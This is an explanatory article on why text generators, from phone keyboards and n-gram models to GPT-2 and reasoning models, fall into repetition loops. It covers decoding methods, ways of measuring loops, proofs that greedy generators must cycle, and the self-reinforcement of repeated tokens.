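# Repetition Loops in Text Generators, from Phone Keyboards to Large Language Models

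## What is a repetition loop in machine-generated text?

A repetition loop is a stretch of machine-generated text in which the program gets stuck repeating the same words or the same point. Loops occur in programs ranging from the suggestion bar of a phone keyboard to the large language models behind chatbots. These programs are autoregressive generators, which means they produce text one small piece at a time and predict each piece from the text so far, including their own output.

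The simplest kind is the verbatim loop. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's model GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model continued with a sentence about a study by researchers from the "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México", then repeated the university's name again and again.

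In a semantic loop, a model repeats the same content in different words. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model, OpenThinker-3 1.5B, working on a competition problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model correctly derived that the four digits in the even positions must sum to 18. It then set the last digit separately but still required the other three even positions to sum to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which is not one of the digits in the problem. Five more times, the model went back to the divisibility rule, derived the 18 again and reached the same contradiction.

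A conversational attractor requires two speakers. In 2025 Anthropic described conversations between two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 that kept ending the same way. According to Ko and Geiping's summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

### How a model writes

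A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit the model reads and writes: a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The probability of a whole text follows from these single steps by the chain rule, which multiplies them together:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The probability of the three words "the whales returned" is the probability of "the", times the probability of "whales" after "the", times the probability of "returned" after "the whales".

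The program generates text by picking one token, appending it to the text and running the model again on the longer text. Nothing in the formula distinguishes tokens that a person typed from tokens that the model produced. The earlier tokens usually come from existing text during training, but a growing share of them is the model's own output during generation, so an accidental repetition becomes part of the text on which the next prediction is based.

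The context window is the longest stretch of text, counted in tokens, that the model can use at once. It may be a word or two in a simple keyboard and hundreds of thousands of tokens in a large model. A loop that runs long enough fills the window, and the model then bases its predictions only on the repeated text.

### Picking a token

The model supplies probabilities, and a decoding method turns them into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. This can miss the most probable text, because a slightly less probable first word can lead to a much more probable sentence. Checking every possible text is infeasible, so beam search approximates. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts (32 in the unicorn example), extends each one, keeps the 32 most probable results and repeats.

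Sampling instead draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. It loops far less, but it can produce incoherent text. From the same unicorn prompt, sampling produced a passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros" and their "paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing". Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often. Two common remedies exclude these tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

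Temperature adjusts how adventurous the draw is. Before there are probabilities, the model gives each token a raw score, or logit, $u_i$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, with the temperature $t$ dividing every score first:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
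|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two probabilities, so A goes from being 2.7 times as probable as B to 7.4 times. As the temperature approaches zero, A's probability approaches 1, which is why a temperature of zero conventionally means greedy decoding.

For loops the difference compounds. Suppose that A is, at every step, the token that continues a repetition. The chance of staying in the loop for ten tokens is 0.665 to the tenth power, about 1.7%, at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it is about 24%. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, build their analysis on this product. As long as a loop continues, its text is known in advance, so one can compute the probability that it survives another round by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. (In real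 models these probabilities do not stay fixed. They usually climb as the repetitions pile up.)

The scores come from training. A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly from web pages, books and code. Developers then usually train it further on example dialogues, human or machine preferences between answers, or rewards for correct results. This post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Both still write one token at a time from a context that includes their own output. Post-training changes which tokens are probable, so it can change both how often a generator loops and what the loops contain.

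### Four things that look alike

In a verbatim loop, a text generator repeats the same string of tokens over and over in one output. In a semantic loop, it restates the same point or reasoning step in different words without making progress.

A loop can change from one kind to the other, and the change seems to be mostly from semantic to verbatim. On another competition problem, about pairs of letters in alphabetical order, OpenThinker-3 1.5B first explained in many different ways that each pair makes a sorted word. It then repeated nearly identical sentences until the output ended. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found the same sequence in the internal activations of a larger reasoning model. They averaged the activations for each sentence and used these averages to sort the sentences into 200 clusters. Before any text repeated, the output was cycling through the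 same few clusters in differently worded sentences. The detailed analysis covers two models, so it is unclear how general this order is.

A conversational attractor is a theme, style or exchange that conversations between models settle into from many different starting points. Ko and Geiping define attractor states as "topic-independent stable sets of behaviors which conversations settle into". This definition doesn't require any sentence to repeat. In their debates between models, one model's habit was to comment on the conversation itself, which it could do in different words each time. A verbatim loop, such as two models repeatedly exchanging the same farewell, is one form an attractor can take.

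Mode collapse is a loss of variety across separate outputs. For example, a model asked for a joke a hundred times might give the same joke ninety times, even though no single answer repeats anything. Verbatim loops, semantic loops, conversational attractors and mode collapse all differ from model collapse, which is the damage caused by training a model on text that earlier models generated.

### How researchers measure loops

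The oldest of the common measures counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, define the repetition score of a continuation as

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

If each word counts as a token, "on the coast on the coast on the coast" contains seven 3-grams, of which three are distinct. Its rep-3, the share of 3-grams that are repeats, is therefore 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. With thirty copies of the phrase it would be 0.97, and a text without repeats scores zero. In *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, Su, Lan and colleagues (2022) report this score for n of 2, 3 and 4, and multiply the three unrepeated shares to get a single diversity score. One of their systems has repeat rates of 3.93%, 0.78%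 and 0.31%, which give a diversity of 0.95.

Because rep-n is an average over the whole text, it can be low even when the text contains a loop. For example, a text might have 1,000 tokens with no repeated 4-gram, followed by a five-token phrase repeated twenty times. The ending is clearly a loop, but rep-4 for the whole text is only about 0.08. A long document with no loop could get the same score if it used many stock phrases.

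Threshold rules avoid this by classifying each output as looping or not, based on whether some string repeats often enough. The result depends on the threshold, and researchers have chosen quite different ones.

| Study | An output counts as looping if | Outputs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Holtzman and colleagues | a phrase of length two or more repeats at least three times at the end | up to 200 tokens of open-ended text |
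| Pipis and colleagues | some 30-token string appears at least 20 times | up to 30,000 tokens of reasoning |
| Duan and colleagues | a repeating unit of digits fills more than 500 tokens | long arithmetic |
| Chen and Wang | a span of four or more tokens occurs at least five times in a row and covers at least 60 tokens | up to 3,000 tokens of prose, reasoning and structured output |

Each rule suits the text it was written for. Duan and colleagues chose a threshold of 500 digits because no problem in their test set calls for more, so a longer run of repeating digits cannot be part of a correct answer. But because the rules differ, rates from different studies cannot be compared directly, and a lower rate in a later study does not by itself show progress. Holtzman and colleagues counted 73.66% of greedy GPT-2 outputs as repetitive, against 0.28% of human texts. Chen and Wang, using a different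 rule, found loops in 21% of structured outputs, such as tables and data records, from the open model Qwen3-4B, and in none of its prose.

Pipis and colleagues tested how much their threshold for counting a loop affected the results. With greedy decoding, the reasoning model QwQ-32B looped in 4% of its outputs when a loop meant a 30-token string appearing 20 times. The rate rose to 49% when a loop meant a 10-token string appearing 10 times. They read the additional cases and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a formula that the solution legitimately used many times. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped less than a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 under the original rule, but more under the looser one.

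A strict test can also miss loops. A loop with a unit of L tokens must run for 19L + 30 tokens before a 30-token string has appeared 20 times. That is 125 tokens for a five-token phrase, but 3,830 for a 200-token paragraph. If the output reaches its length limit before then, the test doesn't count it as a loop. The test may also miss a list that repeats one sentence with a rising item number, if the number breaks up every exact match.

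A third approach is to compress the text with an ordinary program such as gzip, which replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) divides the original size by the compressed size, so a higher ratio means more redundancy. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, describe the inverse ratio, so readers need to check which one a paper uses. The ratio doesn't require choosing n or a threshold, but it doesn't show where the repetition occurs. When researchers compress many outputs together, it also can't distinguish a loop within one text from similarity between texts. Text length distorts the ratio, as it does most measures of diversity.

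Rep-n and the threshold rules miss semantic loops because the strings keep changing. Compression detects some of this repetition, since restatements tend to share words. Researchers can also replace each word with its part of speech before compressing, which reveals sentences that share a grammatical structure. To detect repeated meaning, they need a method like the clusters of Duan and colleagues, or embeddings, which turn passages into lists of numbers that are similar when the content is similar. Ko and Geiping use embeddings to locate where conversations end up. These methods require choices that counting strings does not, such as the number of clusters. Detecting mode collapse requires comparing outputs. Self-BLEU, for example, scores how much each output overlaps with all the others.

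### Stuck, kept stuck, and stuck on what

Even a perfect detector would only show that a loop has occurred. To explain the loop, we have to answer three separate questions, and much confusion about loops comes from mistaking the answer to one for the answer to another.

In the unicorn example, the generator got stuck because something made a second mention of the university score higher in beam search than moving on with the story.

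What keeps a loop going can differ from what starts it. Pipis and colleagues observed that a reasoning model's probabilities look fairly normal when a loop begins and become more lopsided as the text repeats. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a model's own output as reinforcing the repetition once it has begun, often for dozens or hundreds of tokens. A small accident could therefore start a loop that a much stronger effect maintains.

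Neither of the other answers explains what a generator gets stuck on, such as why one loop repeats a university's name and another repeats mutual gratitude. Many reported loops are full of love, thanks and good wishes. That warmth might come from the models' training text, from post-training, or from the way two polite speakers answer each other. It might also reflect which loops people find worth reporting. A generator can get just as stuck on digits as on endearments, so a loop's tone is weak evidence about the mechanism that produced it.

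## Why do n-gram models and phone keyboards go in circles?

An n-gram model predicts the next word from only the previous n − 1 words. A bigram model (n = 2) uses one word and a trigram model (n = 3) uses two. The history has to be short because the model learns by counting word sequences, and most long ones have never occurred before. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, note that even the web is too small to show what usually follows a given sentence.

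To estimate a bigram probability, one counts how often the pair of words occurs and divides by the count of the first word:

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}\,w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with 9,332 sentences from people asking a computer system about restaurants in Berkeley, California. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" comes next 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2533, or 0.33.

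The published counts cover eight of the 1,446 words in this collection. Suppose a generator knew only these eight words and always chose the one that most often followed the current word.

| Current word | Times it occurs | Most frequent successor among the eight | Times that pair occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | 2,533 | want | 827 |
| want | 927 | to | 608 |
| to | 2,417 | eat | 686 |
| eat | 746 | lunch | 42 |
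| lunch | 341 | i | 2 |
| chinese | 158 | food | 82 |
| food | 1,093 | i or to (a tie) | 15 |
| spend | 278 | i or to (a tie) | 1 |

Starting from "i", the generator writes "i want to eat lunch i want to eat lunch" and never stops. The words outside this circle lead into it. "Chinese" leads to "food", and "food" and "spend" are each followed by a tie between "i" and "to", both of which are in the circle.

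The link from "lunch" to "i" is very weak. "Lunch" occurs 341 times and "i" follows it only twice, but every other word in the table follows it even less often. In the full collection, something else usually follows "lunch", often the end of the sentence, so a generator with all 1,446 words would probably produce a different sequence. It would still eventually have to stop or enter a loop.

### Why the top choice must cycle

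The proof is short. Call the last n − 1 words the context. If the vocabulary has V words, there are at most $V^{n-1}$ contexts. A generator that always takes the top word from a fixed table has exactly one next context for each current one, so we can write the step as a function:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t)$$

After $V^{n-1}$ steps the generator has passed through $V^{n-1} + 1$ contexts, but only $V^{n-1}$ different contexts exist, so at least two must be the same, say $s_i = s_j$ with $i < j$. Applying f to both gives $s_{i+1} = s_{j+1}$, then $s_{i+2} = s_{j+2}$, and so on. From step j onward, the generator repeats the $j - i$ words it wrote between steps i and j forever.

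This argument depends on a fixed table, a consistent way of breaking ties, a limit on the length of the context, and no way to stop. It doesn't depend on language or on choosing a probable word, so always tapping the second suggestion would lead to a cycle just as surely. The lack of a way to stop matters in practice. In the restaurant sentences, the most likely thing after "food" is the end of the sentence, with a probability of 0.68, so a model that includes an end marker would often stop before it began to repeat. A phone keyboard offers another word for as long as someone keeps tapping.

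The proof allows a long wait, up to 10,000 steps for a bigram model with 10,000 words. A typical wait is much shorter. Imagine that someone fills in the table by picking each word's successor at random from the whole vocabulary. Until a word comes up twice, following the table is the same as drawing words at random, so this is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for a better-than-even chance of a shared birthday. For N equally likely items, the textbook chapter *Pseudorandom Walks* puts the expected number of draws before a repeat at about

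$$\sqrt{\pi N / 2}$$

For 10,000 words this is about 125. According to PCG's *Random Invertible Mapping Statistics*, a page on random number generators, the path divides evenly on average, with about 63 steps to reach the cycle and about 63 around it.

A model that uses more context takes longer to start repeating. *Cycles in random k-ary maps* (Pemantle, 2004) settled a question posed by the computer scientist Donald Knuth about sequences in which each item depends on several earlier ones. If each item depends on the previous two and there are m possible items, the expected wait before a pair repeats is about $m\sqrt{\pi/2}$. A random trigram table with 10,000 words would therefore run for about 12,500 words before repeating a context, a hundred times longer than the bigram table.

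Real tables are far from random. Many different words have the same top successor, usually a common word such as "the" or "to". Mathematicians call this coalescence, and Arney and Bender measure it by the chance that two different elements have the same immediate successor. The more coalescence, the sooner a path runs into itself. If all 10,000 words led into just 100 common ones, equally often, the expected wait would fall from 125 steps to about 12 or 13. (Which words collect the most traffic in a real table is a question for measurement, and it bears on what loops contain.)

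### Tapping the first suggestion

In 2014 Apple's iOS 8 gave millions of people an easy way to try this. Its QuickType keyboard showed a row of suggested next words, and a user could write a whole message by tapping them. In *The Way We QuickType*, Chang describes writing three messages this way, always taking the first suggestion.

The first message opened with "I love you so much fun and addicting" and then alternated indefinitely between "a good day to be" and "a good time to get". The second began with "So" and came to repeat a 17-word sequence containing "a new one is the best thing ever". The third began with "You" and kept producing "the first time in the first time", with an occasional variation.

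These look like the cycles of a fixed table, but the details do not fit a table with a short context. The same words sometimes had different successors:

| Words just tapped | Next word |
|---|---|
| have to be a good | day |
| day to be a good | time |
| for the first time in the first | time |
| in the first time in the first | half |
| to get a new one is the best thing ever is when | you |
| can get a new one is the best thing ever is when | I |

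A fixed table using four or fewer words of context would have put the same word after "to be a good" both times, so it would need at least five to produce "day" once and "time" once. The third message raises the minimum to seven. The last two rows come from different messages, and a fixed table would need twelve words of context to tell them apart. Counts for contexts that long would be almost all zeros, so a plain table of this kind is very unlikely to have produced these messages.

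The keyboard may have adapted between messages, or combined its word counts with other information. Apple's announcements support both possibilities. MacRumors (2014) reported that QuickType would learn how a user types over time, and The Next Web's *Apple revamps its iOS keyboard with contextual ‘QuickType’ predictive texting* (2014) reported that suggestions would depend on the conversation and the recipient. Adaptation is a less natural explanation for the switch from "time" to "half" within one message. If the keyboard had only raised the odds of the word Chang had just tapped, it should have suggested "time" again. The switch would make sense if the keyboard used more of the preceding words, or if Chang's finger slipped.

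Strictly speaking, then, the proof does not cover QuickType. But a loop can continue while the table changes, as long as the top-ranked word at each step of the loop stays the same. If the keyboard also learns from what the user taps, each pass through the loop may strengthen it.

A user's earlier typing can affect which phrases a keyboard gets stuck on. In a 2017 comment on Explain xkcd's *Swiftkey*, a page about a comic strip on predictive keyboards, a user described writing several reviews of iPhone apps that were due for an update. Afterwards, the keyboard's predictions kept circling through "app app needs to be updated to support the". The loop ended after several rounds, when the text moved on to "a good game" and then to Wikipedia.

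These are all anecdotes, and people tend to share the funny ones, so they show that the mechanism operates on real phones but not how often. In the month iOS 8 came out, two technology columnists at the *Wall Street Journal* published a whole conversation in QuickType sentences, and none of its lines loops. Language Log's *Predictive poetry*, which reprints it, suggests that the columnists may have selected the best lines. In the comments, a reader with a Windows phone reports that it kept returning to "a good day at work". Another describes a predictor that a colleague built from a huge index of web phrases, using up to eight words of context. It fell into some very long loops, and it also reached dead ends such as "and baftas", for which the index held no continuation. We would expect longer contexts to produce both, because they take longer to recur and more of them have no recorded continuation.

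### Drawing at random instead

Programs that choose at random from the same kind of table behave quite differently. Such a program is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. It is named after the Russian mathematician A. A. Markov, who worked out the idea by studying patterns of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, according to American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013).

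The best-known Markov text generator is Mark V. Shaney, a program that three Bell Labs researchers used to post to Usenet discussion groups in the 1980s. Programming Praxis' *Mark V. Shaney* (2009) explains that the program stored every triple of words in its training text, then started from two words and repeatedly chose the next word at random from those that had followed the previous two. It produced sentences such as "Subjectively, I have also acted in this weekend." The posts ramble, but the surviving samples don't get stuck in loops.

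The restaurant counts show why. In the full 1,446-word model, the chance of drawing the whole circuit from "i" through "want to eat lunch" and back to "i" is the product of five probabilities:

$$0.33 \times 0.66 \times 0.28 \times 0.056 \times 0.0059 \approx 0.00002$$

That is about one in 50,000 for a single round, and a second round has the same odds. The top-choice generator always picks "i" after "lunch" because no other word in its small table ranks higher. A random generator picks it only as rarely as it followed "lunch" in the original sentences.

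A random generator could get stuck permanently only if it reached a circle of contexts that each had a single recorded successor. The training text is itself a path through the table, so it could not have left such a circle after entering it, and the circle must be how the text ends. If the table also records where texts end, even that circle has an exit. Top-choice generation, however, can repeat a phrase forever even though every writer in the training text moved on from it.

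Most programs fall between these two extremes, because lowering the temperature makes random draws more like top choices. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, demonstrate this with a tiny neural model that writes only zeros and ones and reads at most three digits at a time. They calculated how many steps it takes before the model's long-run probabilities no longer depend on where it began. At a temperature of 2 this takes about 30 steps, and at 1 about 300. At 0.2 it had not happened after a million steps. The model can in principle leave any state at any temperature, but at a low one this may take impractically long.

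### Neural keyboards and the limit of the proof

Keyboards have since moved away from counting. In 2016, Arnold, Gajos and Kalai reported in *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition* that typical phone keyboards used small bigram models and one commercial keyboard had a neural network. Apple (2023) announced that iOS 17 would use a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, for word prediction.

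That summer Jack Cook examined the related model in a test version of Apple's desktop system and published the results as *A look at Apple’s new Transformer-powered predictive text model* (2023). Cook estimated that it has about 34 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), less than a third as many as the smallest GPT-2. Starting from "Today" and always taking the top suggestion, Cook got "Today is the day of the day and the day of the week", after which the sentence moved on to other things. The model came close to looping, but it put "day" after "is the day of the" and "week" after "and the day of the". A table with four words of context would have chosen the same word both times, because the last four words are the same. One run of about forty words is too little to show whether neural keyboards loop less.

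In principle, the finite-state proof also applies to neural models. A model with fixed parameters and a limited window that always takes the top token must eventually stop or cycle. Zekri and colleagues show that a model with T possible tokens and a window of K tokens is a Markov chain with roughly $T^K$ states. But for GPT-3, with about 50,000 tokens and a window of about 2,000, they put the number of possible transitions at around $10^{9632}$. If each state's successor were random, it would take about $10^{4814}$ tokens on average for a state to repeat.

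Most of those states are gibberish that no model would write, so the count is too high. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests counting only meaningful contexts, about $T b^{K-1}$ of them, where b is the number of plausible continuations at each step. Even if b were only 2, which is surely too low, GPT-3 would have about $10^{621}$ meaningful contexts and a random wait of more than $10^{310}$ tokens.

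A simpler reason why finiteness can't be the explanation is that every new token makes the context longer until the window is full, so no context can occur twice before then. GPT-2's window holds 1,024 tokens, yet Holtzman and colleagues found most of its greedy outputs repeating within 200. The model never returned to an earlier state during those loops. Each repetition added another copy of the phrase to the context, and the model still produced the same next word.

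## Why does the most probable text repeat itself?

GPT-2 gets stuck in loops because the most probable text is usually very different from ordinary text, and because a neural model tends to assign a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs.

The most likely outcome can also be very unusual. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every toss. But its probability is $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$, so it almost never happens. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less likely, but there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8%. About 97% of the time, the number of heads is between 50 and 70.

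Information theory measures the surprise of an outcome with probability p as $-\log_2 p$ bits. A toss of this coin carries 0.97 bits on average, and the average over a long series of tosses is almost always close to that. The sequences whose average is close to 0.97 form the typical set. A sequence of all heads carries only 0.74 bits per toss, so it lies outside the set. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) extends this result to language models, whose long outputs almost always fall in a typical set that is a vanishingly small fraction of all grammatical texts. People's writing seems to have a similar property. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) argues that people tend to convey information at a fairly steady rate, so it would be odd for a person to write a text in which every word is highly predictable.

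The coin example doesn't explain why the most probable text repeats itself. Its most probable sequence is all heads only because heads is the most likely outcome of every toss. In text, the most likely next word changes with the context, so the most probable paragraph could in principle be bland but varied.

### Dull replies and empty translations

Early neural chatbots gave bland replies before repetition loops were much of a concern. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million pairs of consecutive lines from film subtitles and used a wide beam search to find the most likely reply to a message. For "How old are you?", the top reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, compared with −1.64 for "Twenty-five" (values closer to zero are more likely). Only 0.45%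 of the training sentences contained "I don't know", yet it and three other stock phrases, such as "Oh my god", made up 32% of the network's replies.

*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains this by noting that dull replies are all alike, while interesting replies differ from one another. Suppose 1% of people answer a question with "I don't know" and the other 99% divide evenly among 1,000 specific answers. Each specific answer has a probability of about 0.1%, so "I don't know" is about ten times as likely as any one of them, even though only 1% of people say it.

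Li and colleagues' remedy was to pick the reply T to a message S with the highest value of

$$\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

The second term penalizes replies that are probable whatever the message, and λ sets the size of the penalty. When λ is 1, the formula is the pointwise mutual information between message and reply. In practice, the penalty applied only to the first few words, because penalizing the whole reply produced ungrammatical sentences. Distinct words rose from 0.56% to 1.84% of all words generated.

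Li and colleagues trained their networks with the likelihood objective, which makes the observed replies as probable as possible, and got better replies by changing only the rule for choosing a reply. They blamed the objective, but their result suggests that the rule was at least part of the problem, because the trained networks could already produce better replies.

Beam search examines only a few candidates, so any bad result might be due to an incomplete search. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) removed this doubt for machine translation by finding the most probable output. A text's probability can only fall as the text gets longer, so their program can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

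For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the model's most probable German translation was empty. Ordinary beam search with ten candidates missed the most probable output 57.7% of the time, which made its translations much better. They scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, whereas exact search, which always finds the most probable output, scored 2.1.

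Long sentences were the worst affected, and for those over 40 tokens the best-scoring translation was nearly always empty. For example, if each token of a 40-token translation had a probability of 0.8, the whole translation would have a probability of about 1 in 7,500. An empty translation would score higher even if its probability were only 1 in 7,000.

The most probable text isn't always bad, however. When Stahlberg and Byrne made the exact search match the length of the human translation, it scored slightly higher than beam search (37.9 against 37.0, on the roughly half of sentences where this was feasible). A source sentence limits what can be written much more than the opening of a story does.

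### GPT-2's text is too probable

Holtzman and colleagues measured the perplexity of open-ended text by having GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens each. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so predictable text has a low perplexity.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Share ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
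| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The average token has a probability of about 8% in the human text and 67% in the greedy text, which makes the greedy text about $10^{183}$ times as probable over 200 tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed as a remedy, comes closest to the human perplexity. Beam search appears to loop less than greedy decoding, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute much of the decline in looping at wider beams to shorter outputs. When beam search kept 64 or more candidates, GPT-2 stopped immediately after the unicorn prompt, much as the translation model did.

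Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that writing such improbable text is inherent in human communication. They cited the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, according to which speakers avoid stating the obvious. If they are right, a model trained to predict one word at a time will keep ranking obvious continuations first. They doubted that larger models would solve the problem.

Generators loop because they choose probable text, but looping also makes text more probable. Once a loop is running, nearly every token in it is highly predictable, which lowers the perplexity. We therefore can't separate the two effects using the perplexity figures in the table.

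### Each repetition makes the next one likelier

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that when they repeated a phrase in the context, its probability rose with each copy. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, studied this effect systematically. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, where only 0.02% of sentences immediately repeat the one before. Then they took a sentence, pasted up to 100 copies of it into the context and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For a sentence of L tokens, $x_1$ to $x_L$, the average token probability after n earlier copies is

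$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} P(x_l \mid n \text{ copies of the sentence},\ x_1, \ldots, x_{l-1})$$

Researchers measured how repeating a text changes the probability of its tokens, using 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. In all three sets, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. For example, "oranges" is usually more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. The average probability rose further with more copies, then leveled off.

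Pasting in the copies by hand, rather than waiting for the model to loop, shows that self-reinforcement doesn't depend on the model having chosen the sentence, or even on the sentence making sense. The probability of "rounds" rose with repetition in a nonsense string that began "fría backed rounds Manganiello Benzedrine". The same thing happens in loops the model produces itself. In one, about a lunar crater "located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", the probability of "located" rose almost every time the sentence repeated.

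Xu and colleagues divided the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability and found that the likelier sentences were more prone to this, rising to higher probabilities. They also measured the share of tokens that had both become more probable and reached first place in the model's ranking, since greedy decoding will repeat a sentence only if every one of its tokens ranks first. That share was also higher for the likelier sentences, which makes sense because their tokens start closer to the top.

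Here the two ingredients combine. Greedy decoding writes sentences made of highly probable tokens, and these are the sentences that need the least reinforcement to repeat. Sampling writes less probable sentences in the first place, and it can leave a repetition even when the repeating token ranks first. Xu and colleagues did not establish why a network reinforces repetition at all. (One candidate is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever came next.)

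Self-reinforcement also explains why beam search can select a loop. If every token in a loop has a probability of 0.99, 200 tokens of it have a probability of 0.13. At 0.08 each, the average for human text, 200 tokens have a probability of around $10^{-219}$. A loop may need several unlikely tokens to start, but varied text keeps adding them for as long as it continues.

### When does a loop never end?

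How long a loop lasts under random sampling depends on how quickly the chance of escape shrinks. Let $e_k$ be the chance that the generator leaves the loop on pass k. The chance that it is still looping after n passes is

$$S_n = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

If the chance of escaping the loop is 10% on every pass, the chance of still being in it after $n$ passes is $0.9^n$, which falls toward zero. Every such loop eventually ends, after ten passes on average.

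If self-reinforcement halves the chance of escape on each pass, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the product becomes $0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times \cdots$. It approaches 0.813 rather than zero, so about 81% of these loops never end. Nearly all the escapes happen in the first five passes. After that, 82% of the loops are still running, and less than one percentage point more will ever stop.

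A shrinking chance of escape isn't enough to make a loop permanent. If the chance on each pass is 10% divided by the pass number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, and so on), every loop eventually ends, though many take a very long time.

| Passes completed | Still looping, escape chance constant | Still looping, escape chance 10% divided by the pass number | Still looping, escape chance halving |
|---|---|---|---|
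| 5 | 59% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 63% | 81% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 47% | 81% |

In general, some loops last forever if the chances of escape at each repetition add up to a finite total and none of them is 100%. Chances that start at 10% and halve each time add up to 20%. The series 10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on has no finite total, because it is a tenth of the harmonic series.

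Real models probably don't keep halving the chance of escape forever. Xu and colleagues found that the probability of repetition levels off at a ceiling. If that ceiling is below 1, some chance of escape remains on every pass, so under sampling the loop must eventually end. But if the chance of escape levels off at 0.1% per pass, escape takes another 1,000 passes on average, and most outputs would reach their length limit first. Greedy decoding can't escape while every token of the loop ranks first.

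### Training the reinforcement away

If self-reinforcement helps to cause loops, removing it should reduce them even when the decoding method stays the same. Xu and colleagues tested this with a training method called DITTO. They took sentences from the training text, repeated each one until it filled the model's input of 1,536 tokens, and continued training on the result with a special loss. For token l in copy n, the loss is

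$$-\log\bigl(1 - \lvert P_{n,l} - \lambda P_{n-1,l} \rvert\bigr)$$

Here $P_{n,l}$ is the token's probability in that copy and $P_{n-1,l}$ is its probability in the copy before. The loss is lowest when each token's probability is λ times its value in the previous copy. With λ = 0.5, a token with probability 0.4 in one copy should have 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the one after. Half of the updates used this loss, and the other half were ordinary training on normal text.

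The probability of a repeated sentence now dropped rapidly with each copy. With the same greedy decoding, the share of repeated sentences in 100-token continuations fell from 14.50% to 2.85%. The model also predicted real text slightly better, with perplexity falling from 25.68 to 24.33. In comparisons on 100 prompts, judges chose the new model's greedy text over the old model's 84% of the time.

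This is good evidence that self-reinforcement causes loops, because DITTO's special loss penalized only the repetition of whole sentences. It isn't the whole cause, though. Repeated runs of four tokens fell only by half, from 44% to 22%, whereas human text has about 1%. Many repetitions shorter than a sentence evidently remain.

A model that rarely starts a loop could still get stuck in one. A version of unlikelihood training, which penalizes repetition in the model's own output, cut repeated sentences to 0.05%, well below DITTO's figure. But when Xu and colleagues pasted repeated sentences into the context of models trained this way, the probabilities of those sentences still climbed.

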